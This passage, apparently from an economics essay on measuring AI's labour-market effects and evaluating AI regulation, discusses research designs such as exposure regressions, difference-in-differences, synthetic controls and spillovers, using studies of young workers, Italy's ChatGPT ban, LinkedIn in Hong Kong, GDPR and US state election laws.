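The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage hiring, so they could explain the gap if they mainly affected the same occupations as AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity changed the estimate only from −17.9 to −17.8 points, and the gap continued to widen after rates had peaked. This is fairly strong evidence against the interest-rate explanation, but the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may reveal little about how the 2022 increases affected consultants or programmers.

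Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A US tax change in 2022 gave them another reason to cut back, because they could no longer deduct the cost of software development immediately. But the results barely changed when the researchers left out computer occupations, and the gap was only slightly smaller when they left out technology firms.

A broader version of the over-hiring explanation is harder to dismiss. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, 13 before ChatGPT's release and 17 after. The rate was roughly 5 points a year in both periods, so a researcher who extended the 2020–2022 trend would conclude that the release had changed almost nothing.

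Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that after a temporary boom, employment should have returned to its old level and stayed there. Employment in the exposed occupations reached that level in late 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years. This is a good argument that a passing boom isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't identify AI as the cause. The researchers also list pandemic damage to education and the spread of remote work as plausible contributors. Young staff may learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, which would make them less attractive to hire. Controlling for remote work shrank the estimate only modestly, to −15.2 points. However, Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work explained much more of the pattern.

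The result weakens most when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees, which halves the estimate to −9.1 points (standard error 5.3). If graduates had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling, the control removes a real source of bias and the smaller estimate is better. But language models may be especially good at replacing knowledge that people learn from textbooks. In that case, the degree share partly measures exposure to AI, and controlling for it removes some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

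The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the ADP sample, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the relative fall was 2.2 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 5.5 to a rise of 1.1. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the survey weights its respondents may explain some of the difference. Or young people who would once have joined firms in the ADP sample may have found similar work at firms outside it. If so, the ADP data exaggerate the national loss, much as the comparison of German workplaces did.

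### Different measures of exposure

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures of which occupations AI can affect. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13% on all five. The agreement is reassuring, but these measures are mostly estimates of the same quantity, the share of an occupation's work that AI could do or help with.

The results depend on how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies conversations with the AI model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the first kind automation and the second complementary use. When they included both in one regression, an increase of one standard deviation in automation was associated with 9.8% lower employment among 22- to 25-year-olds. The same increase in complementary use was associated with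 1.6% higher employment in that age group, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Workers over 40, however, had significantly faster job growth where complementary use was more common.

This matters for a token tax because a token costs the same however people use it. Suppose that for each dollar of AI spending per $100 of pay, the tax saves 0.5% of jobs if the spending is on automation and destroys 0.5% if it is complementary. If AI-heavy occupations as a group split their spending equally between the two, a researcher who measures exposure by total spending will estimate that b is zero. That estimate would be correct on average but would hide large gains in some occupations and equally large losses in others.

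Unlike ratings of tasks, measures of actual AI use can be affected by the hiring decisions they are used to explain. The index began in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. By then, an employer who had stopped recruiting juniors for reasons unrelated to AI might have turned to AI to do their work.

Ratings of tasks, for their part, can be poor guides to use. An occupation may be highly suitable for AI on paper while its employers forbid it because of confidential data. If the errors in a measure are random, they shrink the estimate towards zero:

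estimated b = true b × Var(true exposure) / [Var(true exposure) + Var(error)]

If half of the variation in an exposure rating is error, a researcher who uses it finds half of the true effect. A researcher who uses a crude rating to study a token tax could therefore conclude that the tax did little when its effect was large. Employers' token bills would measure exposure to the tax much better, and AI companies already have them.

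### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured AI use directly in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. The latest survey has responses from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that did not.

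Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers did not encourage it, but that gap already existed before ChatGPT. Comparing changes over time removes the gap, as a_i does in the exposure equation, and the remaining effect on earnings was close to zero. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects of more than 2% in either direction on users' pay and hours, and on total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. They found no significant effects even among daily users.

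Their explanation is that employers have so far reorganised work instead of changing how much of it they pay for. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the method can detect a change when there is one.

In Denmark, as in the United States, early-career employment fell in several of the exposed occupations. The early-career share of jobs dropped by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of roughly 8%, but it did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The largest difference compatible with the estimates was a third of a percentage point. Since about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, adoption at those workplaces could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points, less than a quarter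 of the decline.

The Danish records stop 18 months before the American ones, but this can't fully explain the disagreement, because the gap in the ADP data was already large in 2024. The two studies may also disagree because they compare different things. Suppose every employer of customer-service staff hired 10% fewer juniors after 2022 because it expected AI to do their work soon, whether or not it had adopted a chatbot. Comparing occupations would show the whole 10% drop, while comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same occupation would show no effect, because both groups had cut their hiring equally.

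Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes of this kind as a possible cause of the decline, along with changes in the wider economy. Their design removes the effect of such changes when they affect a whole occupation. This makes it more convincing than the American study on whether using chatbots has reduced employment at the firms that use them, but less informative about whether the existence of chatbots has reduced hiring across an occupation. In the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of the most exposed young workers fell most in the states with the highest use of Claude relative to their labour force. They could not check whether firms that adopted AI had cut more jobs, because ADP had removed the firms' identities from the data.

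A government planning a token tax could ask for both kinds of data before introducing it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already publishes regular figures on employment by age and AI exposure, which would provide a baseline for comparing occupations. Comparing firms would also require linking each firm's AI bills to its payroll.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

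Counts of the layoffs that companies blame on AI rely on the companies' own causal judgements. Suppose a company lays off 500 people and says that AI replaced them, but falling sales would have led it to lay off 400 anyway. AI caused 100 of the layoffs, but the official count would be 500.

Such counts can also be far too low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap among young workers came from reduced hiring. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the decline was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. A firm might usually lose 100 junior staff a year and recruit 100 to replace them. If AI leads it to recruit only 60, it will have 40 fewer junior staff after a year without laying anyone off.

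Administrative records avoid some of these problems. Researchers in California used unemployment insurance claims and found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in AI-exposed occupations. Like the payroll comparison, their study relies on a measure of exposure rather than on what employers say, so it has the same difficulty separating AI from other causes.

The counts would be an even worse guide to the effects of a token tax, because the tax could change the reasons companies give for layoffs. Casar's bill would tax companies that use open-weight models to cut workforce costs, so such a company would have a good reason to blame its layoffs on weak demand. Reported AI layoffs could then fall sharply in the year after the law took effect, even if companies replaced just as many people with AI as before.

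### An effect on every occupation

Suppose a token tax changes employment in occupation i by

c + b × Exposure_i

where c is the same for every occupation. For the bookkeepers and care workers, with exposures of 10 and 2, the difference in the tax's effect is

(c + 10b) − (c + 2b) = 8b

The common part, c, cancels. In the exposure equation, it becomes part of d_t, along with recessions, interest rate changes and everything else that affects all occupations alike, so we would not know c even if we estimated b perfectly.

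In the German study, c may well have been small. Wages in Wolfsburg had to rise by only 0.2%, so the law could hardly have eliminated many jobs there directly. The design would still miss any effect on the whole country, for example through lower consumer spending. A large c is easier to imagine for a token tax. Michel objects that AI taxes would reduce investment, which could lower wages and employment even in occupations that use no AI.

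Suppose b is +0.5 and the average occupation spends $3 on AI per $100 of pay. If c is zero, the tax raises employment by 1.5%, or about 2.4 million jobs in a country with 158 million. If lower investment also reduces employment in every occupation by 2%, total employment falls by 0.5%, or about 800,000 jobs. Bookkeepers gain the same amount relative to care workers in both cases.

Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of adopters and non-adopters has a similar gap, which they call the "missing intercept" and argue is small in Denmark. The 11 exposed occupations' share of the country's total hours and earnings stayed at about 20%, and 99.5% of workers who did not use chatbots said that AI had not affected their pay. They also used a model of the labour market to argue that adoption was unlikely to have affected other workers much if adopters' own pay and employment had not changed. These checks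 are reasonable for pay, but they would reveal less about young people whom nobody hired, since the survey went only to people who already had jobs in those occupations. If a token tax did change pay and employment at the firms that paid it, the argument from the model would no longer apply, and researchers would have to estimate c from a model of the whole economy or from places without the tax.

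## Comparing states and countries with different rules

A rule that covers a whole state, country or bloc doesn't apply outside it, so other places can sometimes serve as the missing control group. Comparing a taxed country with an untaxed one can also reveal an effect that all occupations share, which an exposure design misses, as long as the tax doesn't affect the untaxed country.

### Two places and two periods

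Suppose one US state introduces an AI safety rule, a neighbouring state does not, and both count AI incidents per million people.

| | Year before the rule | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the rule | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| State without it | 40 | 62 | +22 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the other state's change from the first state's. This gives 15 − 22 = −7, so the rule appears to have prevented 7 incidents per million people. Looking only at the first state would suggest that the rule added 15 incidents, but this ignores the growth in incidents everywhere. Comparing the states only in the second year would suggest that it added 3, but this ignores the 10 more incidents that the first state already had.

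With D = 1 for the state with the rule and D = 0 for the other, −7 is the true effect if

E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | D = 1] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | D = 0]

This comparison relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which exposure designs also need. Here it means that without the rule, the first state's number would also have risen by 22. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call the assumption "fundamentally untestable". Even if the two states' numbers moved together in earlier years, something else could have affected one of them in the year the rule began.

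The assumption also depends on how we measure change. Incidents in the second state rose by 22, or 55%. If incidents in the first state would also have risen by 55% without the rule, there would have been 77.5, and the rule prevented 12.5 instead of 7. When two states start at different levels, incidents can't rise by both the same number and the same percentage in each. The choice of measure matters a lot for outcomes that grow as fast as AI use does, and much less for something like total employment.

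### When places adopt a rule at different dates

States rarely pass the same kind of law at the same time. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, list 26 state laws on AI-generated content in elections. States enacted one in 2019, three in 2023, sixteen in 2024 and six in 2025. The standard way to analyse such data is a regression with "two-way fixed effects":

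Y_it = a_i + d_t + bD_it + e_it

D_it is 1 once place i has the law and 0 before, and the other terms mean the same as in the exposure equation.

With two places and two periods, b is the difference-in-differences from the table above. With several adoption dates, b is harder to interpret. Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, proved that b is a weighted average of all the two-by-two comparisons in the data. Some of these comparisons use places that already have the law as controls for places that adopt it later.

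To illustrate the danger, suppose two states adopt the same safety rule a year apart. The rule prevents 10 incidents in its first year and 30 in its second, and nothing else changes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (rule from year 2) | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| South (rule from year 3) | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Between years 1 and 2, incidents fall by 10 in North and stay the same in South, which gives the correct effect of −10. Between years 2 and 3, South adopts the rule and its incidents fall by 10, while North's fall by 20 because its rule is now working better. The regression uses North as the control group for South and calculates −10 − (−20) = +10. The two comparisons have equal weight here, so b is zero, even though the rule prevented incidents in both states whenever it was in force. If the rule had prevented 50 incidents in its second year, b would be +10, and the rule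 would seem to cause incidents.

The error arises because the effect grows over time. If the rule prevented the same number of incidents every year, North would be a good control for South in year 3. AI rules probably take time to reach their full effect, for the reasons given earlier about compliance and replacing old systems. Goodman-Bacon found the same problem in a study of US divorce-law reforms. His regression estimate was about 3 suicides prevented per million women, while the average effect after the reforms was closer to 5.

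Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the problem by never using places that already have the law as controls. They estimate a separate effect for each group of places g that adopted at the same time, in each later period t:

effect(g, t) = (change in group g's average outcome from period g − 1 to t) − (change over the same periods in places still without the law)

Here g is also the period when the group adopted the law. The controls can be places that never adopt it or have not adopted it yet. Researchers then average the separate effects, using weights they choose themselves.

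In the example, the method estimates an effect of −10 for North in year 2. It gives no estimate for year 3, because by then both states have the rule. If a third state, West, never adopted the rule and stayed at 100 incidents, the method would recover all three effects, −10, −30 and −10, which average about −17. Places that have not adopted a law are therefore valuable to researchers as comparisons, and a national law leaves no such places within the country.

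The faulty comparisons change published results less often than the example might suggest. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) used AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 regressions from 116 economics papers. Switching to a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's reversed the sign of the estimate in 14.9% of comparisons, but only 3.9% of comparisons had both a sign reversal and a difference between the two estimates larger than chance would explain. The newer method's standard errors were 40% larger on average. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) repeated the exercise for two business journals and found that the sign changed in 25.1% of comparisons. That figure comes from fewer than 30 papers, so one or two unusual papers could have changed it a lot.

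A better estimator doesn't make the parallel-trends assumption true. Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to US states that raised their minimum wages between 2001 and 2007 and found that teenage employment fell. But they also tested whether trends had been parallel before the increases, and rejected that hypothesis even after allowing for differences in the places' characteristics. They advised readers to interpret the result with care.

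### One place is one observation

Studies that compare places often have millions of records and very few places. Suppose each place's average outcome also changes for local reasons, such as a factory closing or an election, and that these changes have a standard deviation of s. If N₁ places have the rule and N₀ don't, the standard error of the difference-in-differences is at least

s × √(1/N₁ + 1/N₀)

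With 25 places on each side, this is 0.28s. It rises to 1.41s with one place on each side, and is still 1.01s with one place under the rule and 49 without it. Collecting data on more firms in each place doesn't help, because a local recession affects all the firms there.

When only one place has adopted a rule, researchers can at least construct a better comparison for it. In the synthetic control method, they combine several places without the rule into a weighted average that closely matches the adopting place before the rule began. The weights w_j can't be negative and add up to 1, and the estimated effect in period t is

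Y_1t − Σ w_j Y_jt

where Y_1t is the outcome in the adopting place and Y_jt is the outcome in comparison place j. For instance, no single state resembles California closely, but a mixture of Washington, Texas and New York might have had the same growth in AI jobs for ten years. If California and the mixture separate just after California passes a law, the law is a plausible cause.

To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, researchers repeat the calculation for each comparison place as if it had adopted the rule. If California's gap is the largest of the 20 gaps, the p-value is 1/20, or 5%. With only eleven comparison places, the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 8%, so even a very large effect would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

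None of these methods removes the problem that legislatures choose their laws. Goodman-Bacon found that states that reformed their divorce laws had higher incomes than those that didn't. A constant difference in income would cancel out, but richer states might also change faster. States with many AI companies may be more likely to regulate AI, and their AI use would probably have grown faster than other states' even without regulation. A state that legislates after an unusually bad year will tend to improve even if its law does nothing. Only assigning laws to places at random would remove this source of error by design.

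### State laws on AI in election campaigns

Gueorguieva and colleagues ran one of the first tests of state AI laws to use this design. They collected the campaign websites, X posts and emails they could find from 12,977 candidates for US federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025. AI detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated. Campaigns almost never disclosed AI use, and the researchers found no disclosure in any of the 505 X posts with AI-detected images that they checked.

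The study scored each candidate from 0 to 1 for the amount of AI content and estimated the laws' effects using a regression with two-way fixed effects. Fourteen states adopted a law during the period, which allowed a before-and-after comparison.

| Office | Candidates | Estimated effect of a state law on the score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
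| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

The researchers report no overall association, but a modest reduction among federal candidates. They warn that the differences are not evidence that the laws changed candidates' behaviour.

The overall result is too imprecise to show that the laws had no effect. The average score for US House candidates in 2024 was about 0.06, so the confidence interval for all candidates is consistent with the laws having eliminated nearly all AI content or having increased it by more than a third.

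The federal and overall results are also compatible. State candidates make up 86% of the sample, so they largely determine the overall estimate. The estimate for state candidates, −0.026, is close to the federal one but has a wider margin of error. The data are therefore consistent with the laws having had the same effect on both groups, or no effect on either.

The federal result is also weaker than its confidence interval suggests. A fall of 0.035 from an average of about 0.06 would mean that the laws removed more than half of federal candidates' AI content, which is hard to believe because the laws restrict only a small part of that content. Almost all the federal candidates ran in November 2024, when everyone running in a given state faced the same law, so the before-and-after comparison has to come from the 18 who ran in nine special elections to the House in 2023 and 2025. Of the seven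 states that held those elections, only Utah changed its status between its special election and November 2024, according to the study's list of laws. The federal estimate may therefore depend mainly on two candidates in one Utah race.

The study also measures something different from what the laws regulate. Most of the laws cover "materially deceptive" content, such as a faked recording of an opponent, but the score counts all detectable AI content, including a policy page that a volunteer drafted with a chatbot. Suppose 2% of AI content is deceptive and a law eliminates all of it. The average score would fall from 0.06 to 0.0588, a change too small for the study to detect. The study also excluded video, where some of the most harmful fakes might appear. Its results would therefore look much the same whether the laws prevented all deception or none.

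A second regression in the study relied more on differences between states and less on changes within them. It showed 5.7% more AI content among candidates in states with disclosure laws and 14.8% more in states with prohibitions. The states that passed laws probably already differed from the others, for example because their campaigns had adopted AI sooner, since banning deceptive AI content is unlikely to lead candidates to use more AI.

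### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April. The ban was sudden and affected one country, so other European countries could serve as controls.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban in their 2023 paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also used synthetic controls to show that Italians turned to tools for bypassing internet blocks, including Tor, which hides a user's location.

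A later version of the research, with more than 36,000 users, had more mixed results. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The initial 50% fall is therefore a poor guide to how losing ChatGPT affects programmers in general.

The workarounds mean that the ban's effect was smaller than the effect of losing access. If a share v of users evade a ban and carry on as before,

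effect of the ban = (1 − v) × effect of losing access on those who lose it

If 40% of users evaded the ChatGPT block and average output fell by 6%, output fell by 10% among those who lost access. The people who depended most on ChatGPT were probably also the most likely to evade the block, so their output would probably have fallen by more than 10% if they had lost access. A legislature that wants to know what a ban would do in practice needs the 6% figure, because it includes the effect of evasion. But evasion may be harder under a longer or better-enforced ban, and a month is too short for employers to change their hiring.

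### LinkedIn and the Hong Kong privacy regulator

In August 2024 LinkedIn began using its members' data to train generative AI models. On 11 October it stopped using data from members in Hong Kong, after the privacy regulator there raised concerns, and it resumed on 3 November 2025. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares firms in Hong Kong with firms in Singapore, where LinkedIn kept using members' data, over the year before and the year after the October 2024 change.

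They found that staff turnover in Hong Kong rose by about 15% relative to Singapore. Job advertisements stayed open about 3.4 days (11%) longer, and the share that led to a hire fell by about 6%. Wages fell by about 2%. They attribute these changes to LinkedIn's AI becoming worse at matching people with jobs once it lost access to recent local data.

The analysis of turnover has 280,000 monthly observations of firms, but only one place where the policy changed and one where it didn't. Chen and colleagues' main standard errors allow for correlation within each firm over time, but not for events that affected all of Hong Kong or all of Singapore. Any such event in late 2024 would appear in the results as an effect of LinkedIn's policy.

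As a check, the researchers added South Korea, Taiwan and Japan to the control group. They describe the results as similar, which is fair for the length of time people stay in a job, where the estimated reduction went from 3.8 days to 5.1. But the estimated effect on turnover fell from 0.0020 to 0.0002. We would expect this drop if most of the original effect came from something unusual in Singapore. And with five places in total, the kind of test used with synthetic controls could not produce a p-value below 20% by shuffling the policy between whole places.

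The study's strongest evidence comes from LinkedIn's reversal of the policy. The share of advertisements that led to a hire rose again after November 2025, and a one-off shock in 2024 would not easily explain both the earlier fall and this rise. Turnover also increased more at firms that relied more on recruitment websites, as the researchers' explanation predicts.

The evidence from August 2024 is less convincing. Turnover fell immediately by 0.0042 in Hong Kong and 0.0041 in Singapore when LinkedIn started using members' data. Each drop is nearly a third of the average rate and about twice the effect of the later restriction. A change in training data seems unlikely to affect turnover so quickly. The policy began in both places at the same time, so this part of the study has no control group, and a seasonal change in hiring could have caused the fall.

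Chen and colleagues also compared the United States and Britain, where LinkedIn used members' data, with the European Union, where it did not. Turnover was lower where LinkedIn used the data, but by only 0.0005. The study gives some reason to think that the restriction slowed hiring in Hong Kong, but little basis for estimating by how much.

### What GDPR did to European technology

The EU's privacy law, GDPR, took effect in May 2018, and more researchers have studied it than any AI rule. Several of the best-known studies found substantial costs.

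In a 2022 study of 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store between 2016 and 2019, Rebecca Janssen and three other economists concluded that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared technology start-ups in the EU with those in the United States and found that the European ones had fewer funding rounds and raised less money after the law took effect. Using records from a large cloud-computing company, Mert Demirer and colleagues found that European firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% compared with similar American firms. They estimated that GDPR had the same effect on firms as a 20% increase in the cost of data.

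Tomić and Dragičević reach the opposite conclusion in their patent study of GDPR, the Green Deal and the AI Act, reporting that none of the three reduced EU innovation. One of their reasons is that patent applications kept rising after each one, but this alone is weak evidence, since applications might have risen faster without the rules. Privacy-technology applications grew by 22.6% in the EU around the time of GDPR and by 47.4% in the United States. If the EU would otherwise have matched American growth, GDPR reduced its privacy-technology applications by about 17%.

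That result reverses when they count only "high-quality" patents, which they define as those with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three. On this measure, EU applications grew by 70.9% and American ones by 44.2%, so the same calculation implies that GDPR increased EU applications by about 19%. The definition excludes many trivial patents, but also valuable inventions by teams in a single country, and European teams may cross borders more often because European countries are small.

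Their synthetic control estimates are inconclusive. For GDPR, the best match for the EU before 2018 was a mix of 70% United States and 30% Japan. The privacy share of EU patents then fell 4.6 percentage points below that of the mix (p = 0.25). With only eleven comparison countries, no result could have reached the 5% level, and two of the eleven, Britain and Norway, also came under GDPR. For the Green Deal, no mix of countries matched the EU well, because the EU was already unusually strong in green technology.

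For the AI Act, Tomić and Dragičević had data for only one year after the European Commission's proposal in April 2021. Developers had no duties under the Act until 2025, so faster growth in AI patents in 2021 can at most reflect reactions to a draft. EU spending on industrial policy also rose alongside both the Green Deal and the AI Act, with a correlation above 0.95. They accept that they can't separate the effects of the rules from those of the subsidies, and treat GDPR as the cleanest test because it had no matching subsidy programme. But they report that trends in the EU and the comparison group may not have been parallel before GDPR.

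The studies can disagree about GDPR partly because they measure different things. A developer who removes a small app from the store probably never held a patent. A large company that has to protect its customers' data may invent and patent new ways to do so. The same law could therefore reduce the number of apps and increase the number of privacy patents.

Comparing EU firms with American ones may understate GDPR's effect, because American companies with European customers also have to comply. If investors moved money from European start-ups to American ones, the comparison would instead overstate the loss of investment. Studies of investment and studies of patents may also reach different results because investors can withdraw within weeks of a new law, while research that leads to a patent takes years.

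The findings on data use are probably the most reliable, because cloud records measure firms' behaviour directly and the law was meant to change that behaviour. A 26% reduction in stored data could be good or bad, depending on what firms would have done with the data. None of the four studies measured whether Europeans gained privacy, which was the purpose of the law.

### Different state laws, and attempts to override them

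The 26 state election laws show how much American AI rules vary. Texas bans deceptive AI content in the 30 days before an election, with a penalty of up to a year in jail. Minnesota also has a ban, and the other 24 states require disclosure. California's law applies from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it. Wisconsin's covers AI content intended to influence an election, whether or not it is deceptive. Penalties in Wisconsin are up to $1,000 per violation, while Nevada's law lists none. Outside elections, California regulates developers of the largest models, and many states have no similar law.

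These differences make it risky to treat "having an AI law" as a single policy. Gueorguieva and colleagues could not estimate separate effects for bans and disclosure laws, because neither Texas nor Minnesota changed its status in a way their design could use.

Congress can override state laws, which is called federal preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to preempt many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so preemption requires Congress or the courts to act. In October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown of Ohio proposed a national labelling rule for altered audio and video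 of political candidates.

Supporters of a single national standard argue that different state rules are expensive to follow. A campaign consultant who works in 26 states has to track 26 definitions and deadlines. An AI developer can't easily release a different model in each state, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rule for everyone, even though voters elsewhere had no say. A national standard would also protect people in states that have no law.

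Opponents reply that nobody yet knows which AI rules work, and that one state's mistake harms fewer people than a national mistake would and gives other states a chance to learn from it. This is the old idea of states as laboratories of policy. But states learn little when they don't measure the results of their laws, as the election laws show. Twenty-six states passed laws against deceptive content, and the largest study of the results had to count all AI content because no comparable records of deceptive AI content existed.

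Congress could reduce this problem by requiring every state to use the same definitions and record the same kinds of incidents, while letting each state decide what companies and campaigns have to do. Companies would spend less on dealing with different legal terms, and researchers could compare the results across states.

Preemption could also produce useful evidence. If Congress cancelled state AI laws without replacing them, researchers could compare states that lost a law with states that never had one. If it introduced a national standard instead, states that already had equally strict rules would hardly be affected and could serve as controls, as states with their own high minimum wages did when the federal minimum rose in 1990. Either comparison would work best soon after the change. Companies that had already paid for compliance systems might keep using them after a state law disappeared,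 which would make the old law look less effective than it was.

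## Effects that cross borders and the gap between a regional and a national result

When researchers compare a state that has an AI rule with a state that doesn't, they assume that the rule changes nothing in the second state. Statisticians call this assumption no interference. In principle, the outcome in region i could depend on which of all n regions have the rule, which we can write as Y_i(D_1, D_2, …, D_n). No interference means that only the region's own rule matters:

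Y_i(D_1, D_2, …, D_n) = Y_i(D_i)

AI rules can easily break this assumption, because firms can move work to another region, customers can switch to suppliers there, and people in both regions may use the same AI model.

### Jobs that move to the next region

Suppose regions A and B are the same size and only A introduces an AI rule. The rule causes A to lose 1,000 jobs, of which 600 move to B and 400 disappear.

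| | Change in A | Change in B | Difference, A − B | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A has the rule | −1,000 | +600 | −1,600 | −400 |
| Both have it, and the 600 jobs stay where they are | −400 | −400 | 0 | −800 |
| Both have it, and the 600 jobs disappear | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | −2,000 |

In the first row, difference-in-differences gives a loss of 1,600 jobs, four times the net loss. It counts each of the 600 jobs twice, once when the job leaves A and again when it arrives in B.

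If both regions adopt the rule, employers can no longer avoid it by moving between them. Those who would have moved now have to comply, go abroad or close. If a share s of the 600 jobs in each region stays, the two regions together lose 2,000 − 1,200s jobs, which is between 800 and 2,000. We can't estimate s from a study of the rule in A alone, because every employer in that study could move to B.

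Spillovers can also make a comparison understate a loss. If firms in B supplied the firms that shrank in A, B might lose 200 jobs instead of gaining 600. The comparison would then show a loss of 800 jobs, although the two regions together lost 1,200.

A third region, C, would help if it were similar to the other two but too far away to gain or lose from the rule. Comparing B with C would show the 600 extra jobs in B, and comparing the combined total for A and B with C would show the net loss of 400. But distance does little to isolate a region when firms can send the work over the internet, and even a perfect region C would not reveal s.

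European exports of chip-making equipment to China rose after the US imposed its controls, and some of that rise probably replaced American sales as buyers moved to suppliers outside the rule. A researcher who used European exporters as a control group for American ones would have counted those sales twice, once as an American loss and once as a European gain.

### French graduates competing for the same jobs

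Researchers can measure this kind of displacement by controlling how many people in each area a policy covers. In 2007 the French labour ministry began paying private agencies to give unemployed graduates under 30 intensive help finding work. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. In each group, they randomly assigned one area to offer the help to none of its eligible job seekers, and the others to offer it to 25%, 50%, 75% or all of them. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each area would be offered the help.

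After eight months, they compared how many people in each group had found a stable job, meaning a permanent contract or one of at least six months. These are the results for people who had no job at the start:

| Comparison | Difference in the share with a stable job |
|---|---|
| People offered help, against people in the same areas who were not | +2.5 percentage points |
| People not offered help in those areas, against people in areas with no programme | −2.1 points |
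| People offered help, against people in areas with no programme | +0.4 points |

An ordinary randomised trial would have made only the first comparison and reported a gain of 2.5 points. Most of that gap arose because the programme left the control group worse off. The remaining 0.4 points were too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, reports that all the employment gains had disappeared after twelve months.

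Crépon and colleagues explain displacement with a model in which employers don't create enough new vacancies to match the extra job-seeking. When jobs are scarce, help with searching mostly moves a person ahead of other job seekers. The data fit this explanation fairly well. During the recession, displacement was significant in depressed areas, where unemployment averaged 11.0%, and absent elsewhere. J-PAL reports that it reached 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets. A displacement rate measured in a boom would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate in a recession.

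The evidence is weaker in other respects. The estimate of −2.1 points was significant only at the 10% level. Displacement appeared among men but not women, and the researchers had no solid explanation for the difference. Their model predicts that displacement grows with the share of eligible graduates offered help, but they could not show that it did. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share of them offered help from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by only 9.5 percentage points.

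The design also assumes that nothing spills over between areas, which is plausible because only 17% of eligible young people who found work had to move for it. But Crépon and colleagues had no data on job seekers outside the programme, such as less educated people applying for the same jobs, so total displacement may have been larger. Workers who lost jobs to AI and were retrained at government expense could likewise take vacancies that other people would have filled.

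### The missing intercept

Regions affect one another even when no job or customer moves between them, because they share a central bank, a national budget and financial markets. Let P_it be 1 if region i has the rule in period t and 0 if it does not, and let P̄_t be the average of P_it across all regions. Suppose the outcome follows

Y_it = a_i + bP_it + θP̄_t + u_t + e_it

Here b is the effect of a region's own rule, θ is the effect on every region of the rule applying across the country, and u_t stands for unrelated national events. A researcher who uses time fixed effects estimates

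Y_it = a_i + d_t + bP_it + e_it, where d_t = θP̄_t + u_t

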